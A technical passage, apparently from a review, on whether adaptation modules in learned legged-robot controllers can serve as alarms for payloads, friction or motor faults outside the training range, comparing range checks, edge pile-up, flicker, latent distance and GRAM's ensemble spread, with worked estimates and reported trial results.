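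The errors still contain the evidence, but only in their order and signs. If the noise has a one-step correlation of 0.95, as in the study's illustrations, the average of 20 successive errors from a model that ignores the noise has a standard deviation of $0.85\sigma$, compared with $0.22\sigma$ for uncorrelated noise. An alarm based on the signed average would therefore have a clear signal. Nasvytis and colleagues accumulated PEDM's scores with a CUSUM, which never went off during the 200-step episodes of the pure-noise test. But those scores are squared distances, which discard the signs. Neither study tested an average of signed errors, and the claim holds only for detectors that score each step by the size of its error, not for prediction residuals in general.

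For ordinary changes in physics, the ranking often reverses. On the cart and pole, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.0 on five severe disturbances, while DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. DEXTER was usually ahead on the mild versions. In the November 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues, which did not include correlated noise in its main tests, DEXTER averaged 0.905, slightly below PEDM. DEXTER took about 46 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 12.5 for PEDM. It also took between 4 and 117 milliseconds to score each step, which is often too slow for a controller that runs 100 times a second. Averaging scores over 20 steps also helped Mittag and colleagues' own detector, which is based on prediction errors. On faults of medium strength, it rose from 0.929 to 0.969, but the averaging added four steps of delay.

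The table below assumes a fixed model that takes the action as input, unless it says otherwise.

| Effect | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy payload | Exposed | The legs carry the weight even when the robot stands still |
| Payload, with an integral joint controller inside the model | Exposed briefly, then missed while standing | The controller adds torque until the joint reaches its target |
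| Weak motor | Exposed only under excitation | The motor has to work hard, and the model must receive the command, not the measured torque |
| Slippery floor | Exposed only under excitation | The ratio of sideways to downward foot force has to exceed the friction coefficient |
| Floor with more grip than in training | Missed | The feet hold either way, so the miss is harmless |
| Fault tied to one command | Exposed only under excitation | The robot has to use that command |
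| Delayed readings | Exposed only under excitation | The commands have to change quickly |
| Constant sensor offset | Exposed briefly, then mostly missed | The offset cancels between successive readings |
| Slow wear | Exposed with the original calibration | Frequent recalibration hides it |
| Payload, with a history-based model trained on many payloads | Exposed briefly, then often missed | Beyond the training range, the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates |
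| Noise of unchanged size that becomes correlated | Usually missed by the size of one-step errors | Averages of signed errors should expose it |

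## How adaptation modules estimate dynamics, inside and beyond the training range

The prediction residual should stay near zero on a healthy robot, but an adaptation module's estimate should change whenever the load, the floor or the motors change. To use the estimate as an alarm, an engineer has to know how it behaves when one of those conditions leaves the training range. That behavior depends mostly on how the module was trained.

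### Two phases of training

Kumar and colleagues train their controller in two phases, both in simulation. In the first phase the simulator supplies the true conditions as a list $e_t$ of 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the floor's friction and the height of the terrain under the feet. An encoder network compresses the list into the eight-number vector $z_t$. The policy $\pi$ then chooses an action from the state, the previous action and this vector:

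$$z_t=\mathrm{enc}(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t,a_{t-1},z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so $z$ encodes whatever information helps the robot walk. Its components need not correspond to single properties such as payload or friction.

A real robot has no access to $e_t$. In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues therefore train the adaptation module $g$ to recover $z_t$ from the half-second history $h_t$ of states and actions, which contains 2,100 numbers. Training minimizes the squared error

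$$\left\|\,g(h_t)-\mathrm{enc}(e_t)\,\right\|^2$$

This phase took three hours and 80 million simulated steps.

To generate the histories, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are random at first, and each history is paired with the true $z_t$. If the robot walked using the true $z_t$ instead, the histories would contain only good walking, and the module would have no training examples of the stumbles its own errors cause. The histories therefore include plenty of awkward motion, but only under conditions from the training ranges.

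| Parameter | Training range | Range in simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | 0 to 7 kg |
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Motor strength | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Joint stiffness $K_p$ | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |
| Joint damping $K_d$ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Chance of new values at each step | 0.4% | 1% |

Conditions have a 0.4% chance of changing at each step, which at 100 steps a second means a change every 2.5 seconds on average, so the module is also trained to follow changes. Joint stiffness and damping vary in training but are not among the 17 numbers. A change in either can therefore affect the estimate only if its effects resemble those of something else, such as a weaker motor.

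The simulated tests are a weak check on out-of-range behavior. If they drew payloads evenly from 0 to 7 kg, six out of seven were within the training range. Kumar and colleagues also swept the payload up to 15 kg in simulation, but measured how well the robot walked, not how the estimate responded.

### What the recorded estimates show

Kumar and colleagues also threw a 5 kg load onto the back of a walking robot, and the response was much like the one on oiled plastic. The torso dipped and rose again, the knee torque settled at a higher level, and the gait roughly regained its rhythm. The second and seventh components of the estimate jumped as the load landed and did not return to their old values. The plot for the oil shows the first and fifth components instead.

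A 5 kg load is within the training range, so the module was responding as intended to conditions the policy had trained on. An alarm triggered by any change in the estimate would go off every time the robot picked up an ordinary parcel. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because an ideal module's estimate changes less as the load passes the edge of the range.

### Why an ideal estimate cannot leave the range

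Consider a module that estimates only the payload $p$, in kilograms. For a given history $h$, the average squared error of an estimate $c$ over the training data is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\mid h\right]=\mathrm{Var}(p\mid h)+\left(\mathbb{E}[p\mid h]-c\right)^2$$

The variance does not depend on $c$, so the best choice is $c=\mathbb{E}[p\mid h]$, the average of the training payloads that could have produced the history, weighted by how likely each is given that history. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) states this result for any network trained with squared error on simulated pairs of parameters and data.

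A weighted average of numbers between 0 and 6 is also between 0 and 6. A perfectly trained module therefore never outputs more than 6 kg, whatever the robot is carrying. Training it longer, or on more simulations from the same range, doesn't change this.

To put numbers on it, suppose half a second of walking gives the module the equivalent of one payload measurement $y$, with a Gaussian error of $\sigma=0.5$ kg. If training draws payloads uniformly from 0 to 6 kg, the possible payloads follow a bell curve centered on $y$ and cut off at 0 and 6. Its mean is

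$$\hat p(y)=y+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\alpha)-\varphi(\beta)}{\Phi(\beta)-\Phi(\alpha)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{0-y}{\sigma},\quad \beta=\frac{6-y}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. With a true load of 9 kg and a measurement of exactly 9, $\alpha=-18$ and $\beta=-6$. The fraction is then −6.16, and the estimate is 9 − 0.5 × 6.16 = 5.92 kg. Other loads give the following estimates, again for a measurement equal to the true load:

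| True load (kg) | Ideal estimate (kg) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 4.97 |
| 6 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 5.81 |
| 9 | 5.92 |
| 12 | 5.96 |

Putting a 5 kg load on an empty robot raises the estimate by almost 4.6 kg, even though the load is within the training range. Increasing the load from 5 to 9 kg raises the estimate by less than 1 kg.

The estimate keeps rising beyond 6 kg, so in principle it still distinguishes a heavy load from a very heavy one, but it rises by only 0.36 kg between loads of 6 and 12 kg. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, measured average errors of 11% to 13% of the range for an explicit estimator on simulated robot-arm tasks. An 11% error on a 6 kg range is about 0.7 kg, nearly twice that rise.

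If the module estimates several parameters, each estimate stays within its own training range, but an excess load can also shift the estimates of the other parameters. For example, the module might estimate a 9 kg load as nearly 6 kg and the motors as weaker than they are.

### Latent estimates

The same argument applies to a latent estimate, with encodings in place of kilograms. The ideal output is

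$$\hat z=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{enc}(e)\mid h\right]$$

which is a weighted average of the encodings of training conditions. Each component therefore stays between its lowest and highest training values. The whole vector stays inside the convex hull of the training encodings, meaning the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

A latent estimate is harder to check than an explicit one because there is no established correct value outside the training range. An explicit module that estimates 5.92 kg for a 9 kg load is off by 3.08 kg. A latent module's estimate can be compared with the encoder's output for a 9 kg payload, but training never adjusted the encoder for such a payload, and the policy never learned what to do with the resulting vector.

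Some differences in load may not appear in the vector. If the same gait works for 5 kg and 6 kg, training does not force the encoder to give the two loads different vectors. Kumar and colleagues note that this compression helps control when different parameters have identical effects on the motion, because the module does not have to tell them apart.

An ideal latent estimate can also be a vector that no real condition produces. Suppose light loads are encoded near (1, 0), heavy loads near (0, 1) and medium loads near (1, 1). If the recent motion fits a light and a heavy load equally well, the ideal estimate is their average, (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of the three. Such a vector may therefore mean only that the recent motion was ambiguous.

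### What trained networks do past the edge

Real networks can come close to the Bayesian ideal inside the training range. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that recurrent networks trained across many tasks behaved almost exactly as that ideal would.

Training hardly constrains an adaptation module's estimates outside the training range. In the payload example, a measurement of 9 kg or more would occur about once in 77 billion training samples, while Kumar and colleagues' module trained on 80 million steps. In a training run of that length, the network's output for such a measurement would almost certainly never affect the loss.

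The design of the output layer then matters a great deal. Some networks pass their final value $u$ through a bounded function, for example

$$\hat p=\frac{6}{1+e^{-u}}$$

As $u$ grows, the estimate saturates just below 6 kg, so an alarm with a 6 kg threshold will never go off.

Kumar and colleagues' module has a linear output layer, which sets no such limit. Many networks with linear outputs are built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces joined together, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain that the outermost piece extends indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of ReLU networks become almost perfectly straight lines soon after the inputs leave the training data.

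An estimate extrapolated in a straight line can still be far from the true value. In the payload example, the ideal curve has a slope of 1 in the middle of the range but flattens near the edge, to a slope of only 0.11 at a measurement of 7 kg. A network that doesn't learn this flattening and continues at the mid-range slope estimates 9 kg for a 9 kg load. A network that fits the curve up to 7 kg and continues at the slope there estimates 5.81 + 2 × 0.11, or about 6.0 kg, so it is the worse alarm even though it fits its training data better.

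Xu and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Walking data probably don't extend in every direction, since a payload always presses the knees the same way. Networks built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, are no safer, because they extrapolated well only when the target was itself a tanh curve.

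An estimate may also drift back toward the middle of the training range. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs tended to approach the single value that would give the lowest training error if the network had no input. For squared error, this value is the training average, which would be 3 kg for payloads drawn uniformly from 0 to 6 kg. An adaptation module could therefore estimate an ordinary payload for a severely overloaded robot. However, Kang and colleagues did not test robots, and they found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool a network. The effect may also not appear if a robot is only moderately overloaded and still moves almost normally.

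*TuneNet* (2019) argues that a network trained to output parameters directly would not generalize well beyond its training set, and instead tunes a simulator to match the observed motion. *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to judge whether a parameter's true value is higher or lower than a proposed one. The simulator's settings then move in the indicated direction, training continues around the new settings, and the process repeats, so the search can leave the original range.

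Du and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with starting values that were half or double the true ones. On every task, it matched or beat a version that estimated the values directly. But it uses camera images and keeps retraining in simulation, so it is better suited to helping an engineer investigate an alarm than to helping a robot adapt while it is walking.

### When estimated parameters work better than true ones

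An explicit estimator that predates Kumar and colleagues' work provides some indirect evidence about estimates outside the training range. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) combines a universal policy, which takes physical parameters as an input, with a network for online system identification (together called UP-OSI). The identification network learns to estimate the parameters from the current state and the three preceding states and actions by minimizing the squared error.

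At first, UP-OSI performed much worse than the same policy given the true parameters, because the network had trained only on histories from runs in which the policy had those parameters. Yu and colleagues added runs in which the policy acted on the network's own mistaken estimates, as Kumar and colleagues later did. After three to five rounds, UP-OSI performed almost as well as the policy with the true parameters.

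Yu and colleagues tested UP-OSI on four simulated machines:

| Task | Unknown parameter | Training range |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | Sideways offset of the lower pole's center of mass | −0.6 to 0.6 m |
| Throwing a block to a height of 2 m | Mass of the block | Not stated |
| Hopping forward on one leg | Floor friction | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Pole length and the mass at its tip | 0.2 to 0.8 m and 0.1 to 1.0 kg |

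The hopper shows that an in-range parameter does not guarantee good control. Training covered friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0, but the policy performed well only between about 0.6 and 1.0. On a track with a coefficient of 0.9 and one stretch at 0.55, the friction estimate followed the change during the run, even though friction had never varied within a training run. Hopping probably helps the estimate, since each landing and push-off loads the foot hard enough to provide excitation.

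Yu and colleagues then tested the cart with longer and heavier poles than any in training. They increased length and mass together, from 0.8 m and 1.0 kg to 1.4 m and 1.9 kg, which roughly doubled the original range. UP-OSI controlled these poles clearly better than the same policy did when given the true length and mass.

They tentatively suggest that the network varied its estimates over time, in effect switching between behaviors the policy had already learned. A simpler explanation is that the policy had never received a length of 1.4 m as an input and responded badly to it, while the estimates stayed closer to familiar values. Giving the policy constant values of 0.8 m and 1.0 kg, the edge of the training range, could separate the two explanations. If that worked as well as UP-OSI, the switching would be unnecessary.

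Under either explanation, the better control means the estimates can't have been accurate. If the network had output the true length and mass, the policy would have received the same inputs in both versions and performed equally well. An alarm that used these estimates to detect a 1.4 m pole could therefore have failed even while the cart performed well.

UP-OSI has also performed poorly with many more unknown parameters. Valassakis and colleagues tried it on a Sawyer robot arm, randomizing between 31 and 67 parameters depending on the task. In simulation, it never succeeded at reaching for a target or pushing a block. On the real arm, it failed every reaching and sliding trial, and they considered the pushing policy too dangerous to test fully. The errors of 11% to 13% cited above come from these simulated tasks. Always guessing the middle of a uniform range gives an average error of 25%.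 Valassakis and colleagues also point to aliasing, which no estimator can remove.

### Recent tests on the Unitree Go2

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, from August 2026, compares adaptation modules with explicit and latent outputs on the Unitree Go2, a quadruped of about 16 kg. The robot's policy takes a description of its body as an input. The explicit module estimates four numbers for each of the 12 joints (the resting angle, the torque limit and both ends of the range of motion) and the change in trunk mass in kilograms. The latent module replaces the joint numbers with learned vectors from inside the policy but still estimates the mass change in kilograms. An engineer could therefore compare either module's mass estimate with the training range of 3 kg below normal to 7 kg above.

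The modules were trained on 147 million simulated steps covering 36 combinations of joint limits and trunk mass. They use the last 20 steps of motion, or 0.4 seconds at 50 steps a second. A window of about 50 steps gave the lowest error, but the team chose 20 to balance accuracy and efficiency. After a sudden change in payload or joint limits, the explicit estimates reached the new values within 0.4 seconds, the time it takes for the window to fill with motion from after the change.

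The study scores each version in simulation on a scale from 0%, where the policy assumes an unmodified robot, to 100%, where it receives the true parameters. Both the explicit and the latent version scored consistently high, including with payloads slightly beyond those in the module's training data. However, the scores measure only how well the robot walked, so they can't be used to tell whether the mass estimate still tracked the payload beyond the training range. The UP-OSI result shows that control can be good even when the estimate does not track the payload.

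The hardware tests used the explicit version, with ten trials per condition. The study gives success rates relative to its best result of 80%, which convert to these counts:

| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with the explicit estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its normal motion | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its normal motion | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
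| 2.5 kg payload | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg payload | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Adaptation clearly helped in all four conditions, but all four were within the training ranges, so these trials provide no evidence about out-of-range estimates. Half the trials with 5 kg still failed, although the training range extended to 7 kg.

In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) measured estimation errors inside and beyond the training range. They trained a Go2 to cross narrow beams while carrying 0 to 8 kg of weights in a basket, using an explicit estimate of the torso's mass, center of mass and inertia alongside a latent vector. They tested the estimator in simulation on 1,024 random payloads of up to 12 kg. The errors in mass, inertia and the height of the center of mass were larger for loads of 9 to 12 kg than for loads within the training range. Errors in the horizontal position of the center of mass stayed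 small, so an overload may make some estimates unreliable while leaving others usable.

The mass estimate was also inexact inside the training range, staying somewhat too high throughout the crossing when the robot carried 6 kg on its left side. Near the edge of the range, a similar bias could make a load within the range appear to exceed it.

Accurate estimates would not have solved the control problem, since a policy given the true mass and inertia but no latent vector also did worse at 10 to 12 kg. The full system, using its own estimates, crossed an 8 cm beam in 95.3% of simulated trials with 8 kg on one side and in 69.8% with 10 kg. Across all 49 combinations of load and beam width, its average success rate was 96.5%, compared with 97.8% for the same design given the true values. Estimated parameters therefore did not outperform true ones on average, as they had on the cart-pole, although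 most of these tests were probably too easy to show such an advantage. On the real robot, the system crossed a 15 cm beam with 11 kg spread evenly in the basket, 3 kg more than the heaviest load in training.

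## Turning the adaptation estimate into an alarm

An adaptation module produces an estimate whatever the robot is carrying, so an engineer has to decide which patterns in the estimates should count as a warning. There are five main candidates:

| Test | Alarm condition | Evidence from real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | An explicit estimate lies outside the training range by more than a margin | Only related measurements, on a crane |
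| Pile-up | Recent estimates gather at one end of the range | Offline only, from recorded motion |
| Flicker | An estimate of something constant varies too much or too little | None known |
| Latent distance | A latent estimate lies far from a set of reference vectors | On a crane, with normal runs as the reference |
| Spread | Several estimates from the same motion disagree | On a quadruped, for adjusting control |

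None of these experiments tested an alarm designed to stay quiet throughout the training range and go off outside it.

### Checking an explicit estimate against its range

For a payload estimate $\hat p$ and a training range from $p_{\min}$ to $p_{\max}$, the check raises an alarm when

$$\hat p>p_{\max}+m\quad\text{or}\quad \hat p<p_{\min}-m$$

The margin $m$ allows for estimation error. An engineer can set it by simulating many runs at the edge of the range. If 99.9% of the estimates for a true 6 kg load are below 6.4 kg, a margin of 0.4 kg keeps false alarms at that load to one estimate in a thousand.

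The usual failure is that the alarm never goes off, because an ideal estimate stays inside the training range. A real network's estimate may leave that range, depending on how the network extrapolates, so the engineer should also simulate loads of up to perhaps 12 kg and plot the estimates against the true values. If the curve levels off below 6 kg, no positive margin will make the alarm work.

The estimate's units affect the margin. Ren and colleagues' estimator outputs half the logarithm of the ratio of the torso's loaded mass to its bare mass. If the bare torso weighs 7 kg, an output error of 0.02 corresponds to about 0.3 kg with no load but 0.6 kg with an 8 kg load. A margin in kilograms calibrated on an empty robot would therefore be too small at the upper edge of the load range.

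Checking the range of each estimated value separately can also miss impossible combinations. Ren and colleagues create each training payload by stacking up to eight 1 kg weights in a basket, so the mass, center of mass and inertia change together. An estimate of almost no added mass with a center of mass far to one side could pass every check, even though no stack of weights would produce it.

The crane experiments of Beddow and colleagues show roughly how accurate such estimates are on real hardware. Their network, trained on motor strengths from 50% to 150% of normal, decodes each motor's strength from a latent estimate. When they slowed one motor at a time to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed, the average error was 16.7 percentage points with motion-capture data and 18.1 with camera data. This is about two thirds of the 25-point gap between the bottom of the training range and a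 motor at 25%. The errors were also larger outside the range than inside it, so a range check would probably not reliably distinguish in-range motors from out-of-range ones.

Beddow and colleagues used the decoded values to identify the weak motor, and this worked much better, with success rates of 93.3% and 88.0%. The estimates took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle after a fault.

### Estimates that pile up at the edge

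If a parameter's true value is out of range, an estimator restricted to that range tends to return the nearest value inside it. Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real*, use this tendency to correct badly chosen ranges. Their robot whips a flexible object at a stack of cubes to knock off the top one. Their method uses a recording of the motion to compute a probability distribution over the object's length and stiffness. One version, EDGE, marks a narrow zone at each end of a parameter's range and widens the range when too much of the probability falls in a zone.

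They run this procedure offline, between rounds of simulation, but a similar test could run on a walking robot. It would compute the share of the last $N$ estimates that lie within $\delta$ of the upper edge or beyond it:

$$E_t=\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\mathbf 1\left[\hat p_{t-k}\ge p_{\max}-\delta\right]$$

This test can work even when the range check can't. Take the ideal payload estimator from the earlier example, whose measurements have an error of 0.5 kg, and let the zone begin at 5.81 kg. An estimate lands in the zone whenever the measurement is 7 kg or more:

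| True load (kg) | Share of estimates in the zone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 6 | 2.3% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 97.7% |
| 9 | Nearly 100% |

Suppose the alarm requires three of the last four separate half-second windows to fall in the zone. If errors are independent across windows, an 8 kg load sets it off in 99.7% of two-second checks, and a 6 kg load in about one in 21,000.

A real adaptation module may not be accurate enough for this test. The zone is only 0.19 kg wide, so a small bias can push an in-range load into it or keep an overload out of it. The test also fails if the estimates drift back toward the middle of the range as the motion becomes more unusual.

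A pile-up doesn't necessarily identify the parameter that is out of range. Kamaras and colleagues showed this with a simulated population of predators and prey that had four unknown rates. When the ranges for two of the rates excluded the true values, the estimates of the other two were also wrong, even though their ranges were correct. On a robot, an excessive payload could cause a motor-strength estimate to stick at its lower limit.

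### Flicker in a constant quantity

A strapped-on payload has the same mass from one step to the next, so large swings in its estimate suggest that the module cannot explain the motion with any fixed load. A simple measure is the standard deviation of recent estimates:

$$F_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(\hat p_{t-k}-\bar p_t\right)^2}$$

where $\bar p_t$ is their average. The engineer records $F_t$ during normal walking with several fixed loads and sets the threshold above its usual values. The jump limits that Bao and colleagues describe for resetting estimators are similar, but flicker seems to be only a proposal as an alarm for out-of-range dynamics.

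The test gives a false alarm when the quantity really changes, for example when the robot picks up a parcel. It would avoid many of these alarms if it ignored the first full history window after a jump and then checked whether the estimate settles. The estimate can also flicker in normal operation. Kumar and colleagues trained their module on payloads that changed every few seconds, so it never learned that payloads usually stay constant.

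The history window can also hide rapid fluctuations. If a module roughly averages the evidence over a half-second window, a loose cable that swings twice a second completes one cycle in each window, and its effects largely cancel. A swing that takes two seconds would still show up in the estimate.

An overload can also make an estimate unusually steady. In the ideal payload example, a small change in the measurement changes the estimate by the same amount near 3 kg, but by only about 2.4% as much near 9 kg. The alarm therefore needs a lower threshold on the estimate's variation as well as an upper one. The lower threshold is most useful when the estimate is also close to an edge of the range, because a steady estimate in the middle is usually harmless.

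### Distance from the training latents

For a latent estimate, the engineer can save the module's outputs from simulations across the whole training range and measure how far a new output $\hat z$ lies from this cloud. The Mahalanobis distance works here as it does for residuals, with the cloud's mean $\mu_z$ and covariance $\Sigma_z$: $d_M^2=(\hat z-\mu_z)^\top\Sigma_z^{-1}(\hat z-\mu_z)$. A nearest-neighbor distance instead finds the closest saved vector $z_i$:

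$$d_{\mathrm{NN}}(\hat z)=\min_i\|\hat z-z_i\|$$

In both cases, a high percentile of the distances from separate in-range simulations can serve as the threshold.

Mittag and colleagues warn that the Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to errors in the covariance and assumes a roughly elliptical cloud. Domain randomization may well produce a different shape, because it often draws each parameter uniformly from an interval. Suppose a latent vector has eight independent, uniformly distributed components, one of them proportional to a payload of 0 to 6 kg. The 99% threshold for Gaussian data is 20.1, but 99% of these training vectors have a squared distance below about 14. If the module extrapolates correctly to 9 kg, the average squared distance is 19, which exceeds only the lower threshold. If the module behaves ideally and stops at 5.92 kg, the average is about 10, and the overload goes undetected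 with either threshold.

This failure is general because an ideal latent estimate stays inside the convex hull of the training encodings, and no point in that hull has a larger Mahalanobis distance than the farthest encoding.

The nearest-neighbor distance can detect a vector in a gap inside the cloud, but ordinary conditions may produce such a vector. According to *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), if the dynamics switch partway through the history window, a module like that of Kumar and colleagues outputs an average that represents neither condition well. So picking up a light parcel could cause a brief false alarm.

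No published robot test appears to have measured the distance between a walking policy's latent estimate and its training latents. The closest is a crane study by Beddow and colleagues, which measured the Mahalanobis distance in latent space from ten normal runs of the real crane. Of the 240 test runs, 80 were normal, 40 had something knock the payload or cable, and 120 had a slowed motor. Latent distance alone had an average precision of 0.76 with motion-capture data and 0.69 with camera data, compared with 0.17 for a random signal.

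It worked best for motors at 75% and 50% of normal speed, which were within the training range. It worked less well at 25% and caught even fewer cases when the motor was dead. An alarm for out-of-range dynamics should work best outside the training range. Measuring the distance from normal runs detects any change from the crane's usual condition, including changes the training covered.

The result also depended heavily on how Beddow and colleagues had trained the latent estimate. They trained it to help a network predict the crane's motion. When they trained a latent to help a policy steer the payload, as Kumar and colleagues' module does for walking, the average precision fell to 0.34 with motion capture and 0.29 with cameras. Part of the drop may be because a policy can ignore physical differences that don't affect its choice of action. But people operated the crane in the tests, so the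 drop may also reflect differences between their movements and those of the simulated policy.

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes using latent distance to switch controllers on a simulated particle accelerator. A learned policy runs the magnets until the distance passes a threshold, then a slower, more robust controller takes over. When one magnet moved by up to a meter, the plotted distances rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. If these are squared distances, as in the switching rule, the increase is unimpressive, because 17% of values from the assumed three-dimensional Gaussian would exceed 5, but if they are plain distances, a value of 5 would be extremely rare under the same Gaussian.

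The accelerator's latent vector summarizes the measured beam rather than hidden physical conditions. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) similarly applies the Mahalanobis distance to camera images and arm positions while a real robot scoops rice. These methods can detect an unfamiliar scene, which is a different task from detecting an unfamiliar payload.

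### Disagreement among estimates: GRAM

Another approach is to compute several estimates from the same history and measure how much they differ. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a journal version in May 2026, builds this into the controller of a Unitree Go2. Its adaptation module is an epistemic neural network, which produces a range of answers to show how uncertain it is:

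$$\phi(h_t,\xi)=\phi_{\text{base}}(h_t)+\phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde h_t,\xi)$$

The base network takes the last 16 steps of motion, about a third of a second, and outputs one latent estimate. A much smaller network, the epinet, adds a correction that depends on a random vector $\xi$ and on $\tilde h_t$, which combines the history with the base network's last internal layer. At each step the controller draws eight random vectors to get eight estimates, then computes their mean $\hat\mu_t$ and sums the variances of their components to get the spread $U_t=\|\hat\sigma_t\|^2$.

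Training compares every estimate with the true encoding $z$ from the simulator. The average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb E_\xi\|z-\phi(h,\xi)\|^2=\|z-\mathbb E_\xi\phi(h,\xi)\|^2+\mathrm{spread}(h)$$

Lowering the error thus reduces the spread for histories like those in training. The loss has no term that increases the spread for other histories, so it will be large there only if the corrections extrapolate differently. An overload can produce almost no spread if all the estimates saturate at the same edge of the range. The spread can also be small when the motion is ambiguous, because the loss pulls every estimate toward the same average encoding.

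GRAM uses the spread to set a weight $\alpha_t$:

$$\hat z_t=(1-\alpha_t)z_{\text{rob}}+\alpha_t\hat\mu_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\exp\left[-\beta\max(U_t-\delta,0)\right]$$

The fixed vector $z_{\text{rob}}$ triggers a cautious gait that the policy learned while a simulated opponent applied forces to the robot. Because this vector is all zeros, the formula reduces to multiplying the average estimate by $\alpha_t$. The policy uses the full estimate when $\alpha_t$ is 1 and the cautious gait when $\alpha_t$ is near 0.

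After training, Queeney and colleagues record the spread under in-range conditions. They set $\delta$ to its 90% quantile $q_{90}$ and choose $\beta$ so that the weight is 0.01 at the 99% quantile $q_{99}$:

$$\delta=q_{90},\qquad \beta=\frac{\ln 100}{q_{99}-q_{90}}$$

About 10% of in-range steps therefore reduce the weight, and about 1% bring it below 0.01. The weight falls to 0.5 when the spread is only 15% of the way from $q_{90}$ to $q_{99}$. At 50 steps a second, an alarm for any weight below 1 would flag five normal steps a second on average, and one for weights below 0.01 would flag one every two seconds. These rates are acceptable if the controller only becomes more cautious for a moment, but they are too high for an alarm. An engineer who wants an alarm should threshold the spread rather than the weight, because the weight is the same for all spreads below $q_{90}$. They should use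 complete normal runs to set the threshold and control false alarms.

The training ranges included an added mass of −1 to 3 kg, friction of 0.05 to 4.5 times normal and motor strengths of 80% to 120%, always on flat, solid ground. Queeney and colleagues then tested three groups of conditions in simulation. The "near" group had 6 kg of added mass, a 5° incline, 5 cm rough terrain or a frozen back hip joint. The "far" group had 9 kg, a 10° incline, 10 cm rough terrain or a randomly chosen frozen joint. The scores measure how well the robot followed speed commands, with a maximum of 1:

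| Controller | In range | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Robust training, with an opponent | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Contextual training, with an ordinary adaptation module | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization only | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM's training without the uncertainty gate | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Separate robust and adaptive policies, with a threshold switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

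The best evidence that the spread could work as an alarm comes from a comparison of two training ranges. The weight fell under heavy loads with the original range, but stayed high under the same loads when the range was extended to 9 kg. The spread therefore depended on the training range as well as the load. Outside the range, the weight was low at some steps but moderate on average, so an alarm would have to respond to brief drops. Queeney and colleagues do not report how many out-of-range runs a given threshold would catch.

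### How much the uncertainty gate contributed

GRAM's good performance doesn't by itself show that the spread is a reliable warning. Its gate reduces the weight when the spread is large, but removing the gate lowered the far score only from 0.58 to 0.55 and slightly raised the in-range and near scores. Contextual training scored 0.42 on the far tests, so GRAM kept 0.13 of its 0.16 advantage without the gate. Most of the advantage thus came from training one policy on both ordinary conditions and the opponent's pushes.

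The version with two separate policies is closer to an ordinary alarm because it switches between them at an uncertainty threshold. Its far score was only 0.41, compared with 0.59 for robust training alone. The switch may have activated the robust policy too rarely, or changing between two gaits may have caused problems. Either way, a spread that helps a jointly trained policy can be of little use for triggering a separate backup.

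The hardware trials required the Go2 to walk six meters. On level ground, on 5° slopes up and down, and with a frozen back hip, all three controllers tested completed all 20 trials. GRAM took 8.17 seconds on average, robust training 8.71 and contextual training 9.38. The difficult trials separated the controllers more clearly:

| Difficult condition | GRAM | Robust training | Contextual training |
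|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The advantage over contextual training is large, but 15 successes against 12 is weak evidence for it. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap of at least this size would occur about one time in five. Robust training failed when its wide, cautious gait got the robot stuck. Many of contextual training's failures came as conditions changed, for example at the first step onto the foam. The trials did not include GRAM's training without the gate, so they can't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed on hardware.

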